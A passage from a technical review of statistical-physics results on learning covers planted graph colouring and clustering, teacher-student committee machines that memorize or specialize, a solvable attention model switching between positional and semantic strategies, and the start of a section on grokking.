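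Krzakala and Zdeborová confirmed this on graphs with 100,000 vertices. Between c_s and c_l they also tried simulated annealing and the best other algorithms they had, and none found a proper colouring in polynomial time. At c = 20, sufficiently slow annealing reached the planted state. With three colours, c_d, c_c and c_l all equal 4, the transition is continuous, and the planted problem is easy at every degree.

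### Why the free energy stays smooth

Every proper colouring has zero energy, so at zero temperature only the entropy matters, which is the logarithm of the number of proper colourings. There are qᴺ ways to colour the vertices, and a random edge leaves a given one proper with probability 1 − 1/q. With cN/2 edges, the entropy per vertex is

s(c) = ln q + (c/2) ln(1 − 1/q)

For five colours this equals 1.609 − 0.1116c, or about 0.177 at the clustering threshold. A graph with 1,000 vertices then has roughly 10⁷⁷ proper colourings.

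This is an annealed count. Such a count gives too high a threshold for the binary perceptron, but in colouring it is correct to leading order up to c_c, because the colours are interchangeable and belief propagation has a solution in which every vertex has the same probabilities. The formula is linear in c, so it has no corner or jump at c_d.

The total entropy is also the sum of the logarithm of the number of typical clusters (the "complexity") and the logarithm of the number of colourings in each. At c_d, the complexity jumps from zero to a positive value, and the entropy within a cluster drops by the same amount, because splitting the colourings into clusters does not change their total number. *Statistical Physics of Hard Optimization Problems* (2008) concludes that clustering is not a phase transition in the sense of Paul Ehrenfest, who classified transitions by singularities of the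 free energy.

In the planted problem, c_d is a spinodal, the point where the planted cluster first appears as a separate state. The cluster's entropy is lower than the total entropy by exactly the complexity. This gap shrinks as c grows and reaches zero at c_c, where the two branches cross.

### Quiet planting

Below c_c, graphs built around a colouring have the same properties as ordinary random graphs. Krzakala and Zdeborová call this quiet planting, and their 2015 review explains why it happens. A graph can arise from any of its proper colourings, so planting produces each graph with a probability proportional to its number of proper colourings. Below c_c, nearly all random graphs have the same number to leading order, so planting does not noticeably favour any of them.

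Between c_d and c_c, the student has at least 6.4 examples per vertex but has still learned nothing about the teacher's colours. Even above c_c, the solution space outside the planted cluster looks as it would without planting, so a search that starts at random can miss the cluster. In a test with five colours and 100,000 vertices, a local search algorithm made the same progress on a planted graph as on a random one.

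Only part of this has been proved. Krzakala and Zdeborová report that Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan proved planted and random graphs equivalent up to a degree of 7.81 for four colours, which is below the clustering threshold of 8.35. The thresholds come from the cavity method, which, like the equivalent replica method, is not rigorous.

The order of events may differ in other problems. Xu and Zhang (2021), in *The solution space structure of planted constraint satisfaction problems with growing domains*, studied a model in which the number of possible values per variable grows with the size of the problem. They found that the planted solution separates from a giant cluster before the other solutions split up. This is hard to reconcile with Bayes-optimality, under which a randomly drawn solution should be just as isolated as the planted one. Their test for clustering looks for distances at which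 no two solutions lie, so it may detect the splitting late.

### What clustering changes

Suppose a sampler starts from a typical proper colouring and makes small random changes that keep the colouring proper. Below c_d, it reaches almost all the other colourings in a time proportional to N. With five colours, it eventually agrees with its starting point on 20% of the vertices, the level expected by chance. Above c_d, it stays in its own cluster and keeps some resemblance to its starting point. The time needed to sample all the colourings evenly diverges as c approaches c_d, and is exponential in N between c_d and c_c.

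With four colours, the amount a colouring can change while staying in its cluster also drops abruptly at c_d. In the 2007 calculations of Zdeborová and Krząkała, the average agreement between two colourings in the same cluster jumps there from 25% to a higher value. With three colours, it rises continuously from one third.

Planting allows a direct check of this, because it supplies a typical colouring where sampling one would take exponentially long. When Krzakala and Zdeborová started belief propagation from the planted colouring, it returned to equal probabilities below c_d and kept a bias towards the planted colours above c_d.

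The statistics of a typical colouring stay the same at c_d. The colouring still has zero energy, and each vertex is equally likely to have any of the five colours. Two colourings drawn independently agree on 20% of the vertices, and a student drawn from the posterior breaks 20% of new edges. Finding some proper colouring does not suddenly become hard at c_d either. A simple algorithm that recolours vertices in conflict, and occasionally accepts a change for the worse, found four-colourings beyond c_d in time proportional to N. Zdeborová and Krząkała suspect that the difficulty begins later, when a finite fraction of the vertices in the dominant clusters can take only one colour.

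### Is clustering a change of strategy?

Clustering shows that a sharp transition can leave both training and held-out error flat, but it is a poor example of a change of strategy. Just above c_d, the student can no longer reach most of the other solutions, but it has as little information about the teacher as it did just below, and its colouring doesn't reflect a new way of solving the problem.

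This judgment is based only on single snapshots. Over a long run below c_d, every vertex takes each colour equally often. Above c_d, some vertices take some colours more often than others for as long as a sampler runs, and a second sampler on the same graph may have a different bias. The two samplers can therefore behave differently over long runs, although their errors are the same. But each sampler's bias comes from its starting point and then persists, so this is closer to commitment than to switching.

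The takeover at c_c is a better candidate for a switch, because the typical solution goes from being unrelated to the teacher to resembling it. Held-out error would reveal this change in a student that samples the posterior, but a student using belief propagation from a random start would show no change until c = 16.

### Do the solutions of neural networks stay connected?

Typical solutions of the binary perceptron are isolated from one another, which is an extreme case of clustering. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (Zecchina and Perrupato, 2026) explains that algorithms can still learn because there are also rare, dense clusters of solutions. These clusters contain only a tiny fraction of all solutions, but they attract many algorithms, and their solutions generalize well. Physicists find them by giving extra weight to solutions that have many others nearby.

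Zecchina and Perrupato report a conjecture that the densest clusters of solutions form one connected region up to about 1.1 examples per weight and then break up. The evidence is a replica calculation that becomes inconsistent at that point. The teacher becomes the only solution at about 1.25, so exponentially many solutions still fit the data perfectly when learning becomes hard. For random labels, the corresponding values are about 0.77 for the break-up and 0.833 for the disappearance of all solutions.

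*Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (2025) describes proofs that a suitable gap in the possible overlaps between solutions causes every "stable" algorithm to fail. An algorithm is stable if a small change in its input changes its output only slightly. However, isolated typical solutions do not prove that a problem is hard. According to *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026), algorithms may reach exponentially rare regions by routes that equilibrium calculations do not describe.

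The solutions of networks with continuous weights seem to be better connected. *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network* (Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues, 2025) studied a two-layer network with 1,000 trainable weights and 50 hidden units that had to fit random labels. Gradient descent stopped finding perfect solutions at about 1.8 examples per weight, although theory predicts that solutions exist up to about 2.65. Near 1.8, low-temperature samplers stayed close to where they started, as they would if the solutions were in separate clusters.

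Zambon and colleagues tested whether the solutions were separate by running pairs of samplers from different solutions and penalizing moves that took the two further apart. The samplers in each pair met without making any training errors on the way. Straight lines between the solutions crossed regions of much higher loss, but winding paths avoided them. A trapped sampler is therefore weak evidence that solutions lie in disconnected clusters.

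With only 0.2 examples per weight, the samplers were no longer trapped. Samplers from different starting points explored the same region, and at the lowest temperatures even the straight lines between their solutions had no barrier. Preliminary experiments with correlated real-world data gave similar results. The labels in the main experiments were random, so there was no rule to learn, and it remains open whether moving along such a path would change how a network generalizes.

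## Two-layer networks that memorize or specialize

When the labels come from a teacher network instead of being random, each hidden unit of a two-layer student can come to match one hidden unit of the teacher. Physicists call this specialization. In *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025) calculated when it happens. They also found two other states, in which the student has not identified the teacher's units. In one of these, the student's hidden units have still taken on distinct roles.

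### Three states, two overlaps

The student has N inputs and K hidden units. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies an activation function σ to it, and the network adds up the results:

ŷ(x) = (1/√K) Σₖ σ(wₖ·x/√N) − constant

The constant removes the average of the output. The teacher has the same form. Training changes only the weights wₖ into the hidden units, so the network has NK adjustable weights. Here α is the number of training examples per adjustable weight. The calculation uses the replica method and takes N to infinity before K, so it describes networks with many hidden units but far more inputs.

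There are K² overlaps between student units and teacher units. In a large network, two numbers are enough to describe them, one for pairs of units that match after a suitable relabelling of the hidden units and one for all other pairs. The diagonal overlap m_d is the difference between these two numbers, and q_d is the same difference for two students drawn independently from the Gibbs posterior for the same training data.

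| State | m_d | q_d | Hidden units of the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation-symmetric | 0 | 0 | Each is equally related to every teacher unit |
| Memorizing | 0 | above 0 | They have distinct roles, which two students share but the teacher does not |
| Specialized | above 0 | above 0 | Each aligns with one teacher unit |

A student in the symmetric state has already learned the linear part of the teacher's output. Each of its units has a small overlap, about 1/K, with every teacher unit. Together these overlaps make the sum of the student's weight vectors match the sum of the teacher's, and this sum determines the linear part of the output. Gabrié and colleagues note that committee machines, as physicists call these networks, behave just like linear models when data are scarce.

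With the S-shaped activation erf(x/√2), called Erf below, the linear part accounts for about 95% of the variance of the teacher's output. In *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines*, Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik studied such students with weight vectors of fixed length, measuring error as half the squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs. They derived a held-out error of 1/3 − 1/π, or 0.0150, for the symmetric state. A student that always outputs zero has an error of 0.167.

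The memorizing state is named by analogy with storing random labels. In this state, the training examples have given the hidden units particular roles, but these roles are unrelated to those of the teacher's hidden units. This cannot be the equilibrium state of a Bayes-optimal student, because such a student has q_d = m_d. It requires a mismatch between the student's assumptions and how the data were generated, such as a temperature or weight decay that does not fit the teacher.

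Pérez Ortiz and colleagues illustrate the three states with the activation σ(x) = x², for which the solutions are well separated. Up to α ≈ 0.7, the symmetric state is the only solution of their equations. Two more branches then appear, one specialized and one memorizing. The specialized branch has the lowest free energy as soon as it exists, so the equilibrium student starts to learn the teacher's rule there. The symmetric branch continues at every α, but it no longer dominates. (With this activation, one can also rotate the hidden weight vectors into one another without changing any output, so the student can match the teacher's units only up to such a rotation.)

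### Gradual or sudden specialization

Whether specialization is sudden depends largely on the activation function. Suppose each student unit moves slightly towards its own teacher unit, so that m_d becomes small but positive. This lowers the entropy by an amount proportional to m_d². With the ReLU activation, which leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, the improvement in fit is also proportional to m_d². This improvement grows with the number of examples, and once it exceeds the loss of entropy, the symmetric state becomes unstable and specialization begins gradually. With Erf, the improvement is proportional to m_d³. However many examples there are, this is smaller than the loss of entropy when m_d is small enough, so there is always a barrier to leaving the symmetric state. The parity machine with three hidden units has the same kind of barrier.

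Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, calculated the ReLU threshold for weight vectors of fixed length:

α_c = 2π/β + (π − 2)/2

At β = 10 this is 1.20, and as the temperature goes to zero it approaches 0.57. Below the threshold, the held-out error stays at 0.091. Above it, m_d grows as the square root of α − α_c and the error declines linearly at first, so the slope of the learning curve changes abruptly at the threshold but the error itself does not jump.

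Pérez Ortiz and colleagues replace the fixed length of the weights with weight decay. They also find that ReLU students specialize continuously at β = 10 and Erf students discontinuously at every temperature. Near zero temperature, however, they find a discontinuous transition for ReLU, whereas Afanah and Rosenow find a continuous one at every temperature. The different treatment of the weights' length may be the reason. In Afanah and Rosenow's formulas, the value of α at which the symmetric state becomes unstable towards the memorizing state also approaches 0.57 as the temperature goes to zero. Because the two instabilities nearly coincide at low temperature, a small change to the model could change which comes first.

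Whether there is a threshold also depends on the task. For yes-or-no labels and a Bayes-optimal student, Pérez Ortiz and colleagues find no threshold at a positive α with either activation. The student's specialization grows continuously, starting as soon as the number of examples is comparable to the number of weights.

Physicists had worked out much of this picture in the 1990s. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* found a continuous transition for two hidden units and a first-order one for three or more. *Weight decay induced phase transitions in multilayer neural networks* showed that the student's weight vectors become infinitely long without weight decay, and that weight decay can cause a first-order transition between very long vectors and vectors about as long as the teacher's. Both papers studied Gibbs students at equilibrium. Gabrié and colleagues credit *The committee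 machine* with the first rigorous derivation of the specialization transition.

### How late gradient descent specializes

Pérez Ortiz and colleagues tested their theory on networks with 10 hidden units, 500 inputs and 5,000 adjustable weights. They sampled the Gibbs posterior with Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with random noise added at every step. Each experimental point is an average over 500 sampled students trained on a single data set. Although the theory assumes many hidden units, it predicted the overlaps and the held-out error of these small networks well.

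Some runs started from random weights and others from the teacher's weights plus noise. In the Erf networks, runs that started near the teacher followed the specialized branch from the point where it first exists, before it becomes the equilibrium state. Runs that started from random weights specialized only some way past the equilibrium threshold. Between the points where the two groups specialize, the final state therefore depends on the initial weights.

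Near zero temperature (β = 10,000, with weight decay 0.01), the random runs settled in the memorizing state below the threshold. Gradient descent without noise reached solutions with nearly the same held-out error. This is somewhat surprising, because gradient descent is not guaranteed to find a typical minimum of the loss. The agreement supports using Gibbs calculations for practical training, at least in this small network.

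The theory did not predict when students trained by gradient descent would specialize. ReLU students specialized only at about 2.3 examples per weight and Erf students at about 2.5, which is about 11,500 and 12,500 examples for a network of this size. A Bayes-optimal student's error reaches zero at one example per weight, or 5,000 examples. Between that point and specialization, the data determine the rule, but gradient descent does not find it.

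In the theory, the memorizing state is still metastable beyond the threshold, which explains why gradient descent specializes late but not why it escapes at 2.3 or 2.5. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may be drawn to atypical weight settings that their calculation leaves out. They also mention replica symmetry breaking as a possible reason the Langevin runs specialize late. Each gradient descent curve comes from one data set and one initialization, so the values 2.3 and 2.5 are rough.

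Ahr and colleagues compared a similar theory with stochastic gradient descent on a network with 10 hidden units, 150 inputs and five examples per weight. Their training runs went through plateaus where training and held-out error hardly changed. When they plotted the two errors on these plateaus against each other, most points lay close to the theoretical curves for the symmetric and specialized states, provided the learning rate was not too large. The equilibrium theory therefore described the states in which training stalled, but they did not expect it to predict the number of examples per weight at which training would move from the symmetric state to the specialized one.

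### Which state is stable

Like the number of examples, the strength of weight decay, λ, is a control parameter. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues mapped the equilibrium state of Erf students at zero temperature against both α and λ, with a little noise in the teacher's labels.

With few examples and strong weight decay λ, the symmetric state is stable. Lowering λ below a value λ_m moves the student to the memorizing state. As the number of examples grows, and α with it, the specialized state first appears as a metastable state and then becomes stable. Past this transition, the memorizing state can remain metastable and trap gradient descent. The α at which the specialized state becomes stable also depends on λ. It tends to infinity when weight decay is very strong, and the student then never learns the teacher's units.

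Two students with the same architecture and the same data can thus end up in different states if their weight decay differs. The best value of λ changes abruptly with the amount of data. Below the Bayes-optimal threshold, strong weight decay is best because it keeps the student from memorizing. Above the threshold, λ has to be much smaller so that the units can align with the teacher's, but not so small that the student memorizes again. This best value is near the point where the memorizing state stops being the equilibrium state. A developer who collects more data but keeps the old λ could miss the specialized state.

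### Breaking the symmetry without learning the rule

The change from the symmetric to the memorizing state comes closest to a hidden reorganization. The student's units take on distinct roles, but none gets closer to a particular unit of the teacher. How visible this change is in the errors depends on whether the weight vectors can change length.

Ahr and colleagues kept the length fixed. At β = 100, they found that q_d jumps from zero to a positive value at α ≈ 6.18, while m_d stays at zero. The held-out error depends only on the overlaps with the teacher and among the student's own units. These do not change, so the error remains exactly 0.0150. By their formulas, the training error jumps by only 3%, from about 0.0042 to 0.0043, when the units take on roles. It rises because a student that has not found the rule has more trouble fitting all the examples as they accumulate, and it goes on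 rising until it reaches the held-out error.

Although held-out loss stays flat, the outputs on new inputs from the training distribution do change. In the symmetric state, two independently drawn students share only the linear part of their answers, so they differ from each other as much as each differs from the teacher. Their disagreement, on the same measure as the held-out error, is 0.0150. Just after the jump it is about 0.0138, and it goes to zero as α grows, even though the students get no closer to the teacher. One could therefore detect the change without knowing the teacher, by training two copies of the network on the same data and comparing their answers.

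This result has two caveats. First, the specialized state already has a lower free energy at α = 6.18, so the jump happens within a metastable state, and only a student trapped there would undergo it. Second, Ahr and colleagues warn that their replica-symmetric calculation may be incomplete here. In networks whose hidden units have binary outputs, replica symmetry breaking moves the corresponding change to a smaller α and makes it continuous. If the same happens with Erf units, their change would also be continuous, although the held-out error would still be flat.

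Raising the temperature also delays the change, to α ≈ 139 at β = 10 and α ≈ 489 at β = 5, so noisy training takes hundreds of examples per weight to reach it.

If the length is not fixed but only limited by weight decay, the held-out error is no longer flat. At zero temperature, the symmetric student has q_d = 0 because weight decay has removed everything from its weight vectors except the small part that all units share. Its prediction is linear and the best possible without specialization. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues find that its error matches the Bayes-optimal error when data are scarce. In the memorizing state, the units regain weights of their own, which help fit the training examples but add errors on new inputs.

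Lowering λ never raises the training error of the student that minimizes the total loss. A developer who lowers λ past λ_m would therefore see the training error hold steady or fall while the held-out error rises, which is the usual pattern of overfitting. Ahr and colleagues' finding that the change is invisible thus depends on fixing the length, which people training networks do not usually do.

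### Networks as wide as their input

The networks discussed so far have far fewer hidden units than inputs. In *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) let the number of hidden units grow in proportion to the number of inputs. For Bayes-optimal students, they found two phases, which they call universal and specialized.

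One can see the difference by splitting the activation function into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts. Each part of the teacher's output depends on a combination of all its weights. With 150 inputs, this combination consists of 150 numbers for the linear part, 11,325 for the quadratic part and 573,800 for the cubic part. A teacher with 75 hidden units has only 11,250 weights into them. About that many training examples are more than enough to learn the linear part and enough to make progress on the quadratic part, but far too few to learn the cubic part number by number. The student can learn the cubic and higher parts only by finding the teacher's individual weights, which determine all the parts.

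In the universal phase, the student learns the linear and quadratic combinations and treats everything else as noise. Its error does not depend on how the teacher's weights are distributed, so a teacher with weights of +1 or −1 is as hard to imitate as one with Gaussian weights. In the specialized phase, the student's units align with the teacher's, and its error depends on the weight distribution and falls faster as data are added. For ReLU units, Gaussian weights, moderate label noise and half as many hidden units as inputs, the calculated transition occurs when the number of training examples is 5.54 times the square of the number of inputs. For 150 inputs, that is about 125,000 examples, or 11 per adjustable weight.

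For activations that are odd functions, such as Erf, there is no quadratic part to learn. In simulations by Barbier and colleagues, the error stays constant throughout the universal phase and then drops suddenly at the transition. The learning curve is flat over a wide range of data set sizes before the transition, so nobody could predict the drop from it. The transition is visible in the held-out error, though, provided the student reaches the new phase.

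Algorithms may often fail to find the specialized solution. With binary weights, Monte Carlo sampling found it only when started close to the teacher. With Gaussian weights, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (another sampling method) and Adam (a common variant of gradient descent) sometimes found it from an uninformed start, but the training time seemed to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. These experiments used output weights drawn from a few discrete values. With continuously distributed output weights, the evidence for such difficulty was inconclusive. Barbier and colleagues also adapted a fast message-passing algorithm that matches the universal phase at every data set size, but by construction it cannot specialize.

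Their theory assumes, without proof, that the outputs of several students on the same input follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The main support for this assumption is that the predicted errors agree with simulations. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues compared the theory's Bayes-optimal errors with those from the separate calculation for narrow networks. The two coincide at every sample ratio when the activation has no quadratic part. When it has one, they coincide only if the network is much narrower than its input or the data are very plentiful.

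The whole network specializes in one sharp transition partly because all hidden units are given equal output weights. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) extends the theory to several layers and to unequal output weights. When the output weights are unequal, the units specialize in separate events instead of all together. In networks with more than two layers, the weights within a layer can also specialize to different degrees. A held-out loss that averages over many specialization events could look smooth even if each one was sudden.

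The same order appears during training. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) calculates that a wide student first learns the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher and specializes much later. The number of samples it needs to specialize grows as the rth power of the width, where r is the order of the activation's lowest term above the quadratic. If r is 3, doubling both the width and the number of inputs multiplies the samples needed by eight. But the data set size at which specialization becomes the equilibrium state only quadruples, so the delay gets longer as networks grow.

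## An attention layer that switches from word position to word meaning

In the networks discussed so far, a transition separates students that have found the teacher's rule from students that have not. A model that changed its goal would instead move from one working strategy to another. *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) analyses a small network with two such strategies. One relies on the positions of words in a sentence and the other on their meanings. The amount of training data determines which strategy fits that data better.

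The network is a single attention layer, the main component of the transformers behind current language models. Transformers split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represent each token by a vector. An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the vectors in the sentence. The weights may depend on position, as when each word gives most weight to the one before it, and also on meaning, as when a pronoun gives most weight to a noun it could refer to.

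### One student and a mixed teacher

In the solvable model, each token is a random Gaussian vector xᵢ with d components. A fixed vector pᵢ, the positional encoding, marks the token's place in the sentence, and the student adds it to xᵢ. The student's only trainable weights are a vector Q, also with d components, which gives every token a score:

zᵢ = (xᵢ + pᵢ)·Q/√d

Token i then gives token j a weight proportional to exp(zᵢzⱼ). In a sentence of two tokens, the weight that the first token gives itself is

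1 / (1 + exp(−z₁(z₁ − z₂)))

Each score has a content part, cᵢ = xᵢ·Q/√d, and a positional part, pᵢ·Q/√d. Cui and colleagues use opposite encodings for the two tokens, so the positional parts are m and −m. When m is large compared with the content parts, the attention weights are nearly the same for every sentence. If m = 1 and the content parts are zero, each token's attention weight on itself is 88%. When m = 0, the weights depend only on the words.

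The teacher's attention matrix mixes the two kinds of weights:

T = (1 − ω) softmax(c★c★ᵀ) + ωA

Here the content scores c★ᵢ = xᵢ·Q★/√d come from the teacher's hidden vector Q★, and softmax turns each row of numbers into weights that add up to one. The fixed matrix A does not depend on the words. In the main experiments, it splits each token's weight 60% to itself and 40% to the other token. The teacher uses only meaning at ω = 0 and only position at ω = 1. In between, the student cannot match the teacher exactly, because its single vector Q has to account for both meaning and position.

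Two order parameters describe the student. The first, m, is its overlap with the positional encoding, and the second, θ, is the average of cᵢc★ᵢ, which measures its overlap with the teacher's semantic weights. Training minimizes the squared difference between the student's and the teacher's outputs, divided by 2d and summed over n sentences, plus a weight decay term λ|Q|²/2. In the theory, n and d grow together at a fixed sample ratio α = n/d. Since Q has d components, α is the number of training sentences per adjustable weight.

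### Two minima that trade places

In the calculation, this objective has two relevant minima. The positional minimum has positive m and zero θ, while the semantic minimum has zero m and positive θ. For a sizeable range of ω, the positional minimum is lower when data are scarce, and the semantic minimum is lower above a critical sample ratio α_c. At α_c, the best student's m therefore jumps to zero and its θ jumps from zero to a positive value.

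The threshold α_c increases with ω because a fainter semantic signal takes more data to identify. Changing ω while keeping the amount of data fixed can therefore also cross the threshold, so the task mix is a second control parameter.

The positional student does not use position very well. Cui and colleagues compared it with a simpler layer that has one trainable attention matrix for all sentences and so can only use position. This baseline learns the average of the teacher's attention matrices, and its held-out error is lower than the attention layer's throughout the positional phase. The student does worse because its scores still contain content parts, which are statistically independent of the teacher's when θ = 0 and so only add noise. Its held-out error then equals the baseline's plus two terms, one for the random variation of its attention weights and one for the difference between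 its average attention matrix and the teacher's. Neither term can be negative, so a student with θ = 0 cannot beat the baseline. The semantic student does beat it, but in some cases only at a sample ratio above α_c.

These results come from a calculation, not a proof. Cui and colleagues derived their equations twice, once from a message-passing algorithm and once with the replica method. The first derivation assumes that the algorithm converges, and the second assumes replica symmetry, which is only a heuristic for a loss with several minima. Other solutions may exist, though Cui and colleagues found none with a lower objective.

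### Why the minimized objective does not jump

At α_c, the two minima are equally deep, so the lowest value of the objective is continuous there, even though the weights that achieve it change completely. This is a free-energy crossing at zero temperature, where the free energy equals the minimized objective, as Cui and colleagues show. At a positive temperature, the objective would jump, as the training error of the binary perceptron does.

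The argument also applies beyond attention. Whenever two solutions each change continuously with a control parameter, so does the lower of their two objective values. A developer who always found the global minimum would therefore see no jump in the objective when the best strategy changed.

The slope of the minimized objective against α does change at α_c. Adding a sentence to the training set and retraining the student to the new global minimum raises the minimized objective by at least the loss on that sentence after retraining, and by at most the loss on it before retraining. The slope therefore lies between the average training loss per sentence and the held-out error, which are on the same scale for sentences of two tokens. Above α_c, the semantic branch has the lower objective, so its objective must grow more slowly than that of the positional branch at the crossing, and the slope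 falls there. Seeing this change would require training separate networks on many different amounts of data.

The objective includes weight decay, whereas people usually plot the raw loss. At the crossing,

raw loss (semantic) − raw loss (positional) = (λ/2)(|Q|² (positional) − |Q|² (semantic))

The raw training loss jumps up at the switch if the semantic solution has the shorter weight vector, and down if it has the longer one. As an invented example, an objective of 10.0 could be a raw loss of 9.0 plus a penalty of 1.0 before the switch, and 9.4 plus 0.6 after it. The raw loss is continuous only if the two weight vectors have the same length or there is no weight decay.

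The held-out error need not be continuous. In the calculation for ω = 0.3, it drops noticeably at α_c, when the student begins to use the words as the teacher does, so anyone could detect the switch by testing the student on new sentences. The switch is therefore hidden only in the weakest of the four senses of "flat", and strictly speaking only in the minimized objective.

### Starting near the answer

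Cui and colleagues tested the theory with two-token sentences, d = 1,000 and ω = 0.3, averaging every point over 24 random instances. They ran gradient descent on the full training set for 5,000 steps. The measured overlaps, the held-out error and the difference in objective between the two minima agreed well with the calculation. In further runs with d between 10 and 500, m and θ clustered more tightly as d increased, as expected if the theory becomes exact for large networks.

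The main limitation is that Cui and colleagues chose the starting weights to reach each minimum. They started the weights at the positional encoding to reach the positional minimum, and at the teacher's own vector Q★, which nobody would have in practice, to reach the semantic one. The experiments therefore confirm that both minima exist and which one is lower, but no run moved from one to the other.

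They also trained the layer from random starts, using Adam at α = 2. With d = 100, training could end in either minimum. With larger d, it reached the semantic minimum less often than the positional one, and many runs reached neither. A developer who trained this layer in the usual way might therefore not see the switch at α_c, or at all.

### Which minimum training reaches

*Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* (Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) analyzes training from random starts in nearly the same model. The student sees a new sentence at every step and has a weight vector of fixed length. Because the supply of data is unlimited, the relative depth of the minima depends on the teacher and not on α.

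A random weight vector has almost no overlap with either the positional encoding or the teacher's semantic vector, and it lies close to a saddle of the loss. The student takes on the order of d log d steps to leave the saddle, mainly along the direction of steepest descent, and then quickly aligns fully with one of the two vectors. The steepest direction at the start therefore usually determines whether the student learns the positional or the semantic strategy, and it may not lead to the deeper minimum.

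In the main example, the fixed part of the teacher's attention gives each token 88% of its own weight. The theory predicts that SGD switches from the semantic to the positional minimum at ω ≈ 0.64. In simulations with d = 1,000 and 64 runs at each value of ω, the share of runs that reached the semantic minimum fell at about that point. The change was more gradual with d = 100. At ω = 0.67, most runs miss the semantic minimum even though it is still the deeper one.

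SGD therefore switches minima before the order of their depths reverses. Lowering ω favours the semantic minimum, so at 0.64 it must also be the deeper of the two, and the loss at the end of training jumps up when SGD starts going to the positional minimum instead. The continuity of the minimized objective does not rule out this jump, because it applies only to a student that finds the global minimum.

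For some teachers, the semantic minimum is the only one, but the steepest direction at the start still leads towards the positional solution. SGD therefore moves there first, slows down in a flat region where the loss hardly changes, and later turns towards the semantic minimum. The layer switches strategies within a single run, but the plateau does not reflect a competition between two phases, because there is no positional minimum.

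Positional encodings can also speed up the start of training. In one of Arnaboldi and colleagues' examples, they reduce the number of samples needed to leave the starting point from order d³ to little more than order d. But they also add a local minimum, and SGD can end up there instead of in the best one.

A small change to the teacher removes the transition. Arnaboldi and colleagues describe a variant in which the positional encoding enters the teacher's scores instead of contributing a separate matrix A. A student with the same encoding can copy this teacher exactly at every mixture of position and meaning by pointing its weight vector in an intermediate direction. As the mixture changes, the best student moves smoothly from one strategy to the other. A sharp switch therefore requires both a task that rewards two strategies and intermediate solutions that do worse than either one.

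### Richer attention models

Cui and colleagues repeated their experiments with correlated tokens, a student with two weight vectors, separate weights for the two tokens in each pair, and an extra trainable matrix that transforms the tokens before averaging. The transition still occurred in every case, though the threshold moved. Correlated tokens and separate weights both increased the amount of data needed for the switch to the semantic solution. These runs also started near the known solutions.

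More recent theories cover larger attention models, but they address how a student learns its teacher's weights, not whether it relies on position or meaning. Troiani, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks*, studied several attention layers in sequence. They calculated that the layers of a two-layer Bayes-optimal student become learnable at different sample ratios. Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, found that a single layer can learn the components of its teacher one after another. If the strengths of these components follow a power law, the error also improves as a power law with more data.

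Predicting training is harder in these larger models. In the model of Cui and colleagues, a few overlaps describe the student. Xu, Sagitova and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models*, let the number of weight vectors grow with d. A finite set of order parameters still determines the loss on new data, but the course of training depends on an infinite series of further quantities. Two students with the same order parameters, and so the same loss, can therefore develop differently. Xu and colleagues show that a finite number of these further quantities approximates the course of training very well.

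They also found that whether a student learns can depend on how the attention weights are parameterized. When the two tokens in a pair share weights, the student starts to align with the teacher after about d² log d samples, under a mild condition. With separate weights, it learns nothing with that order of samples unless an early, fast phase of training breaks the symmetry of the starting point.

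All of these attention models assume short sentences and very long token vectors. Bocchi, Negri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalization properties of the token perceptron* that large language models have the opposite proportions, with sequences of up to about a million tokens and vectors of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 components. It is an open question whether the positional-to-semantic transition would stay sharp in that regime.

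### Two ways to count

Cui and colleagues also looked for coexisting strategies in a more ordinary transformer, with one attention layer followed by a fully connected layer. The task was to replace each letter in a sequence with the number of times it appears, so A B B C A B becomes 2 3 3 1 2 3. Each sequence had 15 letters, drawn from an alphabet of 15.

To obtain each solution, they fixed some of the weights at zero so that the attention weights could depend only on position or only on the letters. They then trained the remaining weights on 35,000 sequences. In the positional solution, the attention matrix is almost the same for every input, so the attention layer only pools the sequence and the fully connected layer does the counting. In the semantic solution, attention weights are larger between identical letters, so the attention layer itself picks out the letters to count.

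Next, they unfroze the weights, added a little noise and trained for another 100 passes through the data. The weights moved only about 0.5, compared with about 160 in the first round of training, and each network kept its mechanism. Both solutions therefore seem to be at or near minima of the full loss. This experiment does not show which one ordinary training would find, because each network began without access to the other mechanism.

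In the solvable model, the held-out error shows which strategy the student uses, but in the counting task the two solutions have almost the same error. The average test accuracy was 99.89% for the positional solution and 99.90% for the semantic one. Two networks with these accuracies can disagree on at most about 0.2% of the test answers, even though one counts in its attention layer and the other in the layer after it.

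## Modular addition and late generalization

The letter-counting networks kept whichever mechanism they started with. In grokking, a network changes its mechanism during a single training run, long after it has learned to answer every training example correctly.

The standard test is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. With p hours there are p² pairs to add, and researchers train a network on some of them and hold out the rest. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported that a small transformer can get nearly all the training pairs right but most held-out pairs wrong for a long time, and then learn to answer the held-out pairs too. A year later, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how such a network computes its answers. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), they divided training into three stages: memorization, the formation of a circuit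 that computes the sum, and a cleanup that removes what the network had memorized. The circuit forms while the training loss is nearly flat.

Researchers often call grokking a phase transition. Whether it is one in the physicists' sense is disputed.

### A first-order transition in single neurons

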